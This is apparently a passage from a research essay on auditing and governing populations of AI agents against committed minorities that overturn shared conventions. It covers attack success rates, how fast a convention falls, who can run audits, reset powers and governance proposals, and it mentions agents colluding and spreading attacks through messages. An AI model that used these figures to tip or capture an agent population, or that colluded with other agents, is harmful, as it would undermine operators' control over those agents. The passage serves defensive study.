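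A critical mass defined as the share of agents that succeeds in half of all runs overstates how safe a population is, because an attacker may be able to try many times. A minority that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. An auditor should report the smallest minority that ever succeeds, along with the number of runs. If a minority fails in all 200 runs, its chance of success in any one run is probably below 1.5%.

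This takes a lot of computing. One naming game with 24 agents and 30 rounds needs 1,440 model calls, so 200 runs for each of five minority sizes in each direction need nearly three million. Probability tables greatly reduce the computing needed, but only for agents with a short memory and few possible actions. Forecasting from ordinary logs, as Magistrali and Shani did, also takes little computing and is an option at least for populations that vary enough in their behaviour.

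An audit should also measure how fast a convention falls, because that determines how long an operator has to react. In one run that Bin Tareaf describes, six committed agents among 24 overturned an established convention in 162 interactions, or about 14 per agent. The naming game records who interacted with whom, so an auditor can trace which agents switched first.

A platform's operator is best placed to run such tests, since it knows the network and can copy the agents into an isolated environment. A model's developer can test groups of its own model but usually doesn't know how customers will connect them. Independent auditors would have less reason to play down a bad result, but they would need access to prompts, logs and the network. In an open network with many owners, possibly no one has access to all of these. Publishing the results in full would show attackers which agents to target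 and how many they need.

### Governance

Research on governance has reached similar conclusions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls for evaluations of agents in groups, infrastructure for identifying agents, and attention to who is liable when several agents together cause harm. Liability is hard to assign here because each monitor that follows the majority may be working as designed, and the agent that started the change may have left the population. Audits and interaction logs would at least show how the change began.

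Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that securing agents one by one doesn't secure the network they form. The free-form messages that let agents handle new tasks also let them collude and spread attacks, so restricting those messages makes the agents less useful.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' security and identity. Standard identities would make it easier to limit how many agents one operator can run, but regulators could not use them to tell whether a population of correctly identified agents is close to tipping.

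A regulator or operator could partly resolve the conflict between stability and correction by keeping the ability to switch all the agents at once. The population could then resist any small group but still leave a bad convention when a legitimate authority decides it should. For payoff-maximisers in the basic game, the authority only needs to switch everyone to x until their memories are full of it, because no agent then gains by going back. Agents with a strong leaning towards y would drift back, so the authority would also have to change the model, the prompt or the payoffs.

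Such a reset needs an owner with access to every agent, and anyone who steals that access can impose a bad convention just as quickly. Requiring several independent people to approve each reset would reduce this risk but delay the response to an attack. In an open network with many owners, no one could order a reset, so the members would have to agree in advance on who may call for one and what evidence that member must show.
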